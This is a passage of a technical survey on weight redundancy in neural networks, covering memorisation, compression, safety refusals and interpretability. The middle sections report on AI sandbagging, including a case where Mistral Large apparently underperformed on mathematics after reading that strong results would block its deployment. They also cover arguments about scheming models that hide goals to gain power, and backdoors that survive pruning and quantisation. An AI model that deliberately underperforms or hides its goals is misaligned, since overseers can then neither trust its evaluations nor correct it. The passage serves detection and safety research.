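Training can still produce this behaviour, because small savings add up over a long run. In 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount used for Llama-3-8B, the token occurs about 15,000 times, so predicting it well saves 150,000 nats. According to the description-length theory for singular models, the best tolerance for that much data is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats, and the weights count by that standard. But measuring a difference of 10⁻⁸ nats would take billions of test tokens, so compression experiments can't use a tolerance that strict.

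### Memorised text in flat directions

Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction in weight space, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along each direction is 0.1. A direction that all the passages use, with a curvature of 5 for each, has an average of 5. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts those used for shared skills above those used for memorised passages, even though each passage is most sensitive to its own direction.

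Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used this effect to suppress memorised text in an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). They split weight matrices into components, each pairing one input direction with one output direction. Using about 20 million tokens, they estimated each component's curvature as the average squared activation along its input direction times the average squared slope of the loss along its output direction. In three of the 32 feed-forward layers, they kept the components that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.

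| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model could exactly continue 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages, down from 99.9%. In one mathematics problem, it wrote out the same working as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on one of the rarest kinds of fact, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds barely changed.

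The removed components were informative even on average, since removing them raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, a 0.18-nat increase in loss. Curvature may not be essential to the result, because removing small singular values suppressed recitation about as well at a similar perplexity. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that low-curvature directions could contain precise mechanisms, such as those for arithmetic, as well as memories.

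A later experiment shows directly that the ranking depends on the inputs. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 10% of the images, which it could learn only by memorising. They then calculated the Fisher information for the same trained weights twice, first from correctly labelled images and then from a sample that included the wrong labels, and each time kept only the steepest directions. With the correctly labelled images, keeping a small number of directions preserved ordinary accuracy better than it preserved the memorised labels. With the mixed sample, this difference shrank in one late layer and disappeared when they edited all the layers together.

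Whole attention heads can also look useless on one kind of text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched the 1,200 heads of GPT-2-XL for heads it didn't need on Wikipedia articles. Switching off 729 heads found this way improved perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16, but the model recited only 473 memorised passages, down from 5,540. Switching off 729 heads at random raised perplexity to about 147. When they repeated the search with a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they found a different set of 558 removable heads.

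The perplexity improvement may come partly from specialising the model in Wikipedia text, because the researchers chose and tested the heads on the same benchmark. The model may also still store much of the text it no longer recites, because a single wrong token counts as a failure to recite.

The choice of sample also affects the pruning of single weights. For models that write out their reasoning, *Think Before You Prune* (2025) reports that scoring weights on the model's own reasoning instead of web text improved performance by 31–48% where web text had worked badly.

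### What compressed networks forget

Average accuracy can also hide losses on inputs that the test includes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each of several levels of sparsity. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the change in 637 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly from the average. At 30% sparsity, 68 classes did, little more than the 50 expected by chance at their significance threshold.

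At 90% sparsity, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' on about 10% of test images. These images were unusually hard, and even the unpruned networks classified only about 40% of them correctly. People who inspected a sample judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the differences may reflect faulty labels.

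Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, proposed that small weights in language models look dispensable on easy tasks but hold knowledge that hard tasks need. In one test, a model with 7 billion weights answered multiple-choice questions with five worked examples in the prompt. Removing up to 14% of its weights, smallest first, did not lower its accuracy. The same pruning did lower accuracy when the prompt had no examples. Further training on the hard tasks did not restore the lost performance. Hard inputs are not necessarily rare, but the result again shows that the number of removable weights depends on the test.

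Recent studies disagree about whether compressed language models lose rare facts first. Wang and Bagci applied seven kinds of damage, including pruning and quantisation, to eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Of the facts a model knew before the damage, it lost those with rare answers first. For capital cities, survival had a rank correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and its capital appeared together in a large collection of text. But Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that three models lost a larger share of their accuracy on well-known subjects than on obscure ones.

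Two differences in method could explain the conflict. Wu and colleagues sorted facts by the popularity of the subject, not the answer. When Wang and Bagci held the frequency of the answer (the capital) constant, the frequency of the subject (the country) barely predicted whether a fact survived. Wu and colleagues also compared accuracy on all questions, which includes correct guesses. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of questions about popular subjects and 10% of questions about obscure ones, and 5 percentage points of each figure come from guessing. If compression halves the model's real knowledge but leaves guessing unchanged, accuracy falls to 22.5% and 7.5%. The model then appears to keep 56% of the popular facts and 75% of the obscure ones, although it has lost half of each.

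Other evidence suggests that rare knowledge is more fragile, at least under pruning. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that pruned models lost more of their specialised, long-tail knowledge than of their broad academic knowledge, and that the gap between the two was only modest after quantisation.

Pruning reduces accuracy much more in some languages than in others. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda. Accuracy on questions that required a written answer fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, which is presumably much rarer in the training text.

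Across nine languages, removing the weights lowered the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer was correct from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share with at least one correct answer among ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The removed weights had often helped the model rank the correct answer first, but the remaining weights still held enough information to produce many of the lost answers.

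### Safety behaviour

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but such requests are rare in ordinary text and hardly affect the average loss. Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. In nine of them, a standard quality score improved or fell by less than two points, while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used 4-bit methods. Formats with five or more bits produced no such cases.

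The largest model had about 7 billion weights. The quality score measured similarity to reference answers, which is a crude test. Quantisation also changes nearly every weight slightly, so the experiment doesn't identify particular weights that produce refusals.

Pruning offers better evidence on that point. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that spares the parts of a model most relevant to refusal. After 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat was removed, the model chose correctly between refusing and answering 74% of the time with this method, compared with 58% with an ordinary one. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports weaker safety after every kind of quantisation tested, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites cases in which compression made a model refuse more often.

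Two compressed models can also have the same average loss but fail differently. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) describes models that passed the usual checks, including a limit of about 15% on the rise in perplexity, but invented steps when carrying out a written procedure. At the same perplexity, replacing weight matrices with simpler approximations caused this failure, but pruning did not.

### No effect, or no effect yet seen

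A weight that looks uninformative may have no effect on the network's output for any possible input, or it may affect the output only for untested inputs or for a few rare inputs in the test. An example of the first case is a ReLU neuron that outputs the positive part of *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 3, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are inputs between 0 and 1. The neuron always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights have no effect.

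If the 3 becomes 1.999, the neuron is active only when both inputs are almost 1. If inputs are spread evenly over the range, this happens for about one in two million. A test on 65,536 random inputs has a 97% chance of including no such input, and the neuron then looks the same as the dead one. If the test includes one, the output changes on that input, but the average may hardly move.

| Method | Weight affects no possible input | Weight affects only untested inputs | Weight affects rare tested inputs |
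|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss or curvature | No effect found | No effect found | Effect usually below the tolerance |
| Comparison input by input | No effect found | No effect found | Effect found |
| Proof covering all valid inputs | Absence of effect proved | Effect found | Effect found |

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, proved that some connections in small image classifiers could be removed without changing the output for any possible image. They used an optimisation program to find every ReLU neuron that was inactive for all valid inputs, which they could delete, or active for all of them, which they could merge with others. Two inputs are enough to show that a neuron is in neither group, but proving that it belongs to one has to cover every valid input. Deleting and merging neurons eliminated about 40% of the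 connections in classifiers of handwritten digits, which had been trained with a penalty that pushed weights towards zero. The largest networks had 1,600 hidden neurons, far fewer than a language model.

Sampling can only put an upper limit on how often an unseen effect occurs. If the effect never appears in *n* independent random tokens, its frequency is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 20 million tokens, that limit is about one in 7 million, so the sample could easily miss an effect on one token in a billion. The limit applies only to text of the same kind as the sample.

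Extrapolation can go further for some behaviours. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each tested query was to produce a specified behaviour, then used the highest probabilities to forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. The method requires knowing which behaviour to look for. It would probably fail if only one exact phrase triggers the behaviour, because the tested queries would give no sign of it.

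When the test does include the rare input, comparing the original and altered networks on each input separately can reveal the change. A 10-nat rise in loss on one of 65,536 tokens raises the average by only 0.00015 nats, but it is obvious in a list of the individual changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) recommends counting "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 5% of answers change in each direction, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of answers have flipped.

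Tests that examine only the stored weights need no inputs, so they could detect a learned pattern in a weight matrix even if no test input had ever activated it. But these tests can't show which inputs the pattern affects.

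## Whether unused weights make concealment easier

If a network can lose many of its weights without doing worse on any test, it might seem to have room for content that the tests don't reveal. The worry that unused weights make concealment easier depends on four premises:

1. Many weights have no effect on the behaviour that people measure.
2. Content placed in those weights would leave the measured behaviour unchanged.
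3. A person, or the training process, could place content there.
4. People inspecting the network would miss it.

A file that a person stores in the weights can meet all four conditions. It is harder for a mechanism that changes what the network does to meet them all, and harder still if the mechanism has to arise in training.

### Stored files and working mechanisms

Many of the digits in a network's weights are unused, at least in the mostly small models described earlier. A person could hide a file in them, and tests of the network's behaviour wouldn't reveal it. But the network couldn't use the file, because its output is nearly the same whatever those digits are, so the file couldn't make the network deceive anyone. A separate program would have to read the file, and rounding the weights would erase it.

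Training also stores data, such as a telephone number in the training text, because predicting the number lowers the loss. The stored number therefore affects the output when the right words come before it.

A mechanism has to recognise the inputs on which it should act and then change the output, so its weights are informative on those inputs. For example, the neuron described earlier that is active only when both its inputs are almost 1 looks unused in most tests, but its weights matter on those inputs. For such a mechanism, premise 1 can mean only that the tests left out the inputs on which it acts. The mechanism is hidden because those inputs are rare, and a test can miss a rare input however many of the network's weights are in use.

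A model can hide an ability without having weights set aside for hiding it. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In most of their experiments, they prompted an ordinary model to answer incorrectly. Its weights were the same as when it did its best, so it hid its ability using weights that it also needed for other work.

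Spare weights matter more when the hidden addition is large. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) showed in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* that a person can use a network's excess capacity to hide a whole second network, and that detecting it can be computationally infeasible.

### How much room a mechanism needs

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights can store 252 billion bits. A mechanism of a million bits would take up about 4 millionths of that, or the capacity of about 280,000 weights. The million-bit figure is illustrative, but a mechanism a thousand times larger would still take up only 0.4% of the capacity.

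Even if language models fill their capacity, that gives little protection against a small hidden mechanism, because a full model could make room by forgetting something. If a model had trained on 15 trillion tokens and the mechanism displaced a million bits of memorised text that had each been useful once, the average training loss would rise by about 0.00000005 nats. If each bit had been useful 1,000 times, the rise would be about 0.00005 nats, which is still too small for most tests to detect.

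### Whether scheming costs weights

The most discussed kind of concealment that could arise in training is scheming. A scheming model has a goal that its developers didn't intend, and it performs well in training so that it can gain power and pursue that goal later. The weights behind its goal and planning would be in use, because they would help produce its good answers throughout training. The number of spare weights could still matter if scheming takes more or less capacity than honest good behaviour, because training might then favour one over the other.

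In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that scheming saves capacity. He compares models that understand what their developers want and perform perfectly in training. Their pictures of the world and procedures for making plans are much the same, so the difference in complexity comes from their goals. A model that shares its developers' goal must specify it in full, which takes a lot of information if the goal is complicated. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one such as collecting gold coins.

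Hubinger argues that a schemer needs extra computation to work out what its developers want, but no extra weights, because its model of the world already contains the necessary knowledge. It can derive the right behaviour from that knowledge in its activations each time. He therefore expects a preference for simple models to favour scheming and a preference for fast ones to count against it.

He doubts that speed will matter much. In one translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data made the worst predictions on new data. He takes this as evidence that a strong preference for fast models would make them generalise badly. But smaller models have fewer weights as well as less computation, so the experiment can't show which of these made the predictions worse.

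Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, estimated how many weights a simple goal would save. If a model with a trillion weights used 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept would take a million weights. If a schemer's goal took only one weight, leaving out honesty would save 999,999 weights, about a millionth of the model.

Even that estimate is probably far too high, because a schemer still has to understand honesty to fake it. The saving is only the difference between pointing to a complicated concept and pointing to a simple one. Picking one concept out of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, takes 50 bits. Carlsmith calculates that, at one bit per weight, the saving is at most about 50 weights.

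Scheming's extra computation looks larger, as a share of what the network has available, than its saving in weights. Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along with training takes ten of them, scheming uses 0.1% of the available steps, while a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but that other features of training could easily outweigh both. The reasoning may also need weights of its own. If the model stores the conclusion that it should do well in training, instead of deriving it every time, that conclusion takes up space much as a goal would.

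These savings matter only if weights are scarce. Carlsmith thinks the best reason to expect training to favour algorithms with fewer weights is that the freed weights can do other useful work. Freeing a few more weights gains nothing in a network that already has idle ones, and even in a full network, freeing 50 out of a trillion has a negligible benefit. The same applies to computation. A transformer runs all its layers on every token, so extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it takes up steps that the model needs for the task.

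Training could still favour simple functions for some other reason, such as the soft inductive bias described earlier, but critics doubt that this makes scheming more likely. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, then calling schemers simple already assumes that they are likely. The paper also argues that a planning procedure that could serve any goal is inefficient, because the network has to keep information that is useless for its actual goal. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was safe to do so.

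*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) disputes Hubinger's view of speed. It also distinguishes the length of the program a network implements from the number of steps the program takes and the number of logic gates needed to build it. A schemer could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none is a count of weights. The debate rests on rough estimates of such measures, and these estimates give little reason to think that the number of spare weights decides whether training produces a schemer.

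### Whether training would remove an idle mechanism

If no training input activates a mechanism in a network, the gradient of the loss is zero for any weight that only this mechanism uses, so plain gradient descent neither builds nor removes the mechanism. Hubinger similarly argues that once a scheming model performs as well as it can regardless of its goal, training puts no pressure on the goal to change, "except for regularization updates".

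The most familiar of these updates is weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, it multiplies every weight by 0.99997 at each step. After 100,000 steps, a weight that the loss never affects shrinks to about 5% of its original size, and a signal that passes through two such weights in a row shrinks to about 0.25%. But 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with the same decay setting and a learning rate of 0.00001 would shrink the weight by only 0.1%. A short round of fine-tuning might therefore leave an idle mechanism almost intact, even though long training with weight decay would erase it.

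Training could break the mechanism sooner by changing what earlier layers compute. The mechanism takes its inputs from those layers, so it may stop responding to the inputs it should act on. Weights that useful behaviour also needs are more stable, because the loss rises if they shrink too far. Idle weights are therefore a poor place to store a mechanism that has to last through a long training run.

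This makes premise 3 doubtful for content that arises in training. Gradient descent can produce unwanted behaviour on inputs outside the training data, but as a side effect of adjusting weights for some other purpose. This limit doesn't apply to a person, who can train a mechanism into a network on chosen inputs and then stop.

### What compression removes

If hidden mechanisms sat in idle weights, pruning would remove them before it harmed anything else. Researchers can check this with backdoors, which are behaviours deliberately trained into a model that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) notes that researchers first developed pruning to remove backdoors for use on classifiers, and that the method is difficult to transfer to language models.

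*ToxScreen* (2026) reports pruning tests on language models with different backdoors, including one that suppressed refusals. Removing whole attention heads or feed-forward layers weakened that backdoor faster than it weakened the model's general ability, as expected if the backdoor used weights the model could spare. Removing single weights throughout the model cut the backdoor's success rate to about 2%, but it also reduced the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

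The result was different for a backdoor involving sentiment. Removing half of the heads or layers lowered the backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26% and the model's MMLU score from 58% to about 44%. The backdoor kept about 57% of its success rate, and the model kept about 58% of its general knowledge, measured as the MMLU score above that expected from guessing. In some cases the backdoor grew stronger as the model got worse. *ToxScreen* concludes that this backdoor was spread at least as widely as general ability, so there was no separate set of dispensable weights to remove.

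Rounding is even less effective against backdoors. According to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors in image classifiers still worked more than 99% of the time after each weight was stored in 8 bits instead of 32. Rounding that coarse would erase a file kept in the low-order digits, but the backdoors survived because they depended on the leading digits, as the classifiers' ordinary behaviour did. Rounding also cut the defences' overall detection rate from 20% to zero. A check that finds backdoors in the original model may therefore miss them in the compressed version that people use.

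### Adding noise to the weights

Adding noise to a model's weights can reveal a hidden ability if it disrupts the hiding before it disrupts the ability. Tice and colleagues added a random number from a bell curve to each weight and measured accuracy. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeating this with five sets of random numbers. They then calculated the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without it. An ordinary model should get worse as the noise increases, so its ratio should stay close to 1.

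The largest model tested had about 120 billion weights. The ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were. A simple classifier given only the ratio distinguished the two groups with 96% accuracy, even for models it was not trained on.

The largest ratios exaggerate how much ability the noise recovered. A model that follows an instruction to answer incorrectly can score below chance. If it gets 5% of four-option questions right and the noise only makes it guess at random, its accuracy rises to 25% and the ratio is 5. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are more convincing because guessing hardly helps. The ratios there were 1.5 to 5.0 for sandbagging models and 1.00 to 1.14 for the others.

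In one GSM8K experiment, Mistral Large was looking through files when it found a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics. It then solved 66.6% of 30 problems, though nobody had told it to underperform. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Luck is unlikely to explain the perfect scores, because a model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million. Even with 500 noisy versions, the chance of at least one perfect score would be only about 0.3%.

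*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal account of when adding noise should reveal a hidden ability. It assumes that, as noise grows, the link between a trigger and the hiding breaks before the ability does. From that point the model answers as an honest version would with the same noise, and more noise only makes its answers worse. For example, if the link breaks at a noise level of 0.002 and the ability at 0.005, the ability is visible between those levels. If the link broke only at 0.006, noise would never reveal the ability. Which breaks first depends on how each relies on the weights, and can differ from model to model.

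The method also detects only concealment that is active during the test. Sandbagging lowers the test score, so disrupting it raises the score. A backdoor has no effect on ordinary test questions, which lack its trigger, so the score won't reveal the backdoor, even if noise destroys it.

Researchers still use noise as a baseline. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares noise with simpler methods, such as putting correctly answered examples in the prompt or starting the model's reply with a promise to answer correctly.

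### The auditing game

A harder test gave much weaker results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners looked for sandbagging in five models that another team had prepared. Two of the models had learned to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the investigators classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

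The investigators didn't use noise during the game, so the researchers tried it afterwards. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the variation between cases. Noise often improved the sandbagging models slightly even when they had the password. In models merely prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

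Training rather than prompting can't fully explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues found ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 in two models trained to hide abilities behind a password. The starting score may explain part of it, since at least one of the models in the game imitated a weaker model instead of failing outright, and a model that already scores 50% can't have a ratio above 2. If a model has thoroughly learned to hide an ability, the hiding may also withstand about as much noise as the ability does.

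A small amount of training worked far better than noise. After training on one correct demonstration of a task, both sandbagging models performed it at their full level. One example contains far too little information to teach the whole task, so the ability must already have been in the weights. But this was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, because a demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too.

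A demonstration could also fail if it came from the wrong task. One model underperformed on many tests, and training it on a single science question raised its accuracy at tic-tac-toe to 100%. The other underperformed only on a test of hacking skills. Demonstrations from other tasks did not restore its performance on that test, so the investigators classified it as honest.

People had trained both models when to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model whose sandbagging arose from its own goals might be harder to restore. Natural examples of sandbagging were scarce when they ran the game. In July 2025, UK AISI reported no evidence of sandbagging in its past tests of many models, although it had searched only for overt signs.

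## Why unused and interfering weights make networks hard to read

If most of a network's weights are uninformative, the network could be easier or harder to understand, depending on whether we know which weights matter. Suppose that only 10,000 of a network's million weights do. Someone who knows which ones can ignore the rest, but anyone else has to examine all million, 99% of which may look like meaningful connections but play no part in what the network does.

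Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so the one that training reaches can mislead researchers about the network's algorithm. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider this a central obstacle to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's algorithms from its weights and activations.

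### Three kinds of degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues describe three sources of this freedom. One is a fixed relation between the activations in a layer. Suppose a layer has two activations, *f*₁ and *f*₂, which are never negative, and *f*₂ is twice *f*₁ on every training input. The next layer has these weights:

| | Weight from *f*₁ | Weight from *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | 2 |
| Second neuron | 5 | −1 |

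Because *f*₂ = 2*f*₁ on every training input, the first neuron receives *f*₁ + 2*f*₂ = 5*f*₁, and the second receives 5*f*₁ − *f*₂ = 3*f*₁. The rows (5, 0) and (3, 0) would give the same results. Someone reading the original matrix would conclude that *f*₂ inhibits the second neuron, although *f*₁ and *f*₂ always vary together in the training data. In either row, raising the second weight by 1 and lowering the first by 2 leaves the neuron's input unchanged on that data. The matrix therefore has two flat directions, and only two of its four parameters are effective. In general, each such relation between features removes one effective parameter for every neuron in the next layer.

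These matrices give different outputs on inputs that break the relation. If *f*₁ is 1 and *f*₂ is 0, the original matrix gives 1 and 5, while the simplified one gives 5 and 3. Weight decay reduces this risk by favouring the smallest weights that produce the same outputs when the relation holds, here the rows (1, 2) and (0.6, 1.2). With those rows, raising *f*₁ by 2 and lowering *f*₂ by 1, which would break the relation, does not change the outputs. But all four weights are non-zero, so the matrix looks no simpler.

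A second kind of degeneracy occurs when later layers use a layer's outputs only in certain combinations. Suppose both neurons are positive on every training input and the rest of the network uses only their sum. As long as both stay positive, only the column totals, 6 and 1, matter. The relation between *f*₁ and *f*₂ then reduces these totals to a single effective parameter, because the four weights together compute 8*f*₁.

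The third kind involves ReLU neurons that are positive on exactly the same inputs. If two such neurons output *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the next layer computes 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂, then adding the first neuron's incoming weights to the second's makes the second neuron output *h*₁ + *h*₂. The next layer can then get the same result by computing −*h*₁ + 3(*h*₁ + *h*₂), but the first neuron now appears inhibitory. Ten such neurons can have 100 flat directions of this kind, whereas ten neurons that are positive on different inputs have only the ten that come from rescaling each neuron.

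### An effective parameter count

To measure how many parameters remain after allowing for such freedom, Bushnaq and colleagues propose an effective parameter count,

*N*(ε) = 2ε · d ln *V*(ε)/dε,

where *V*(ε) is the volume of weight settings within a tolerance ε. This is twice the learning coefficient, with two changes. The loss now measures how far a network's outputs move from those of the trained network, so two different functions with the same average error no longer count as equivalent. The tolerance also stays at a chosen size instead of shrinking to zero, because a trained network contains noise that isn't worth explaining.

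For a single weight with the loss 0.01*w*² + *w*⁴, the count is about 0.5 at a tolerance of 0.01 and about 1 at a tolerance of 0.000001. The quadratic term dominates only when *w* is very close to zero, so it has little effect on the count at a loose tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how to choose the tolerance ε but suggest that it should depend on the question. For example, if several networks learn the same task from different random starts, the variation between them could set the tolerance.

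They conjecture that a description free of all this degeneracy would need only *N*(ε) numbers. They also show how to rewrite simple ReLU networks so that at least one connection disappears for each parameter lost to the first or third kind of degeneracy. A practical method based on these ideas produced sparse, interpretable descriptions of toy models but was much less useful for large language models, possibly because it describes a layer using no more directions than the layer has neurons, and a network may represent more things than that.

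### Superposition and virtual weights

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap. Researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a network has to pass three features through a layer with two activations and then recover them. It can give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart, and use the same six numbers to encode and decode them. Multiplying the encoding and decoding matrices gives nine virtual weights, one from each feature to each output. The weight from a feature to its own output is 1, and the weight to each of the other two outputs is −0.5.

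Ideally, the six weights of −0.5 would be zero, but a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. When only one feature is active, these weights do no harm because the ReLU sets the negative outputs they produce to zero. When two features are active at a strength of 1, each copy comes out as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well if the features are rarely active together. The network needs all five of its non-zero weights, but two thirds of its virtual weights are useless or harmful.

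*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied a larger version of this problem, in which a network copied 100 features through 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 2% of the time. The encoding matrix had 2,000 weights, which expand to 10,000 virtual weights. Only 100 of these connect a feature to its own copy. The other 9,900 are interference weights, which exist because the features share too few dimensions. In a second network trained from a different random start, the 100 wanted weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first network.

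In that model, the wanted weights were mostly larger than the others, so a size threshold would have separated them fairly well. The researchers then built a harder case, in which 128 features passed through 16 dimensions and the network had to reproduce a sparse pattern of connections between different features. The wanted and unwanted weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real language models, so discarding small weights would remove some real connections and keep some noise.

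Interference can also be defined in two ways. If a connection should have a weight of 1 but superposition reduces it to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under one definition. Under the other, a weight counts as real rather than interference if removing it entirely would raise the loss, as it would here. The second definition is easier to apply to a trained model because nobody knows the ideal weights.

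Deleting interference can improve a toy model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the virtual weights of a close copy of the harder model, and keeping only the top-ranked ones gave a lower loss than keeping them all. But overlap between features can also help, because features that tend to be active together can overlap so that each strengthens the other's signal, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026).

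Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less than real ones for alignment, but they aren't fully convinced, and they have low confidence in all the claims in their note. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If so, anyone studying adversarial examples would have to keep the interference weights.

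### A one-layer transformer, expanded

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary English text and code. It had one layer, about 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and its parts passed information to each other through 256 shared activations. To make the feed-forward part easier to read, they trained a transcoder, a wider substitute with 4,096 features, and added back the difference between its output and the original's.

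They then multiplied the matrices along each path through the model. The 5,120 inputs were the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and the outputs were the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Four attention heads each had their own set of virtual weights.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current input to next-token score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
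| Current input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to next-token score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| How strongly one input attends to another | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
| Attended input to next-token score | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attended input to feature | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |

The total is about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original weights.

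Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight *w* that leads to a token's score, it is

½*w*² × average of *s*²*p*(1 − *p*),

where *s* is the strength of the source and *p* the token's probability. Suppose one weight is 2 but leads to a token with a probability of one in a million, and another weight from the same source is 0.5 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.3. The smaller weight is about 13,000 times as effective.

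A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it makes them worse. A weight can help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding the sign of the average requires measuring the loss on a lot of text.

### A connection that never helps

The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows how a large weight can be misleading. The model reads the word in pieces and has to predict that "E" follows "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to a next-token score is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse. If the weight adds 2 to the score of "utions" and brings its probability to 0.001, removing the weight lowers the loss on "E" by about 0.0009 nats.

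The model still predicts "E" because several paths contribute to the scores. The direct path from the current input gives its largest boost to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the feed-forward path to "ATION". All three are wrong, but "E" scores fairly high on every path and has the highest total. The other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that its large weight has little effect. Ranking the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and moves "utions" far down the list.

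Large weights are misleading for some features but not others. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful, but those for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words led to Arabic text and were ineffective or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

Even a large weight that does affect a feature can mislead when read alone. One feature was active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Position also had an almost equal and opposite effect through attention, so the two nearly cancelled. Negative weights from other kinds of blank space were more informative. They kept the feature inactive unless attention supplied much stronger evidence.

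### How many virtual weights are useful

Turner and colleagues deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Deleting many of them had little effect on the loss.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

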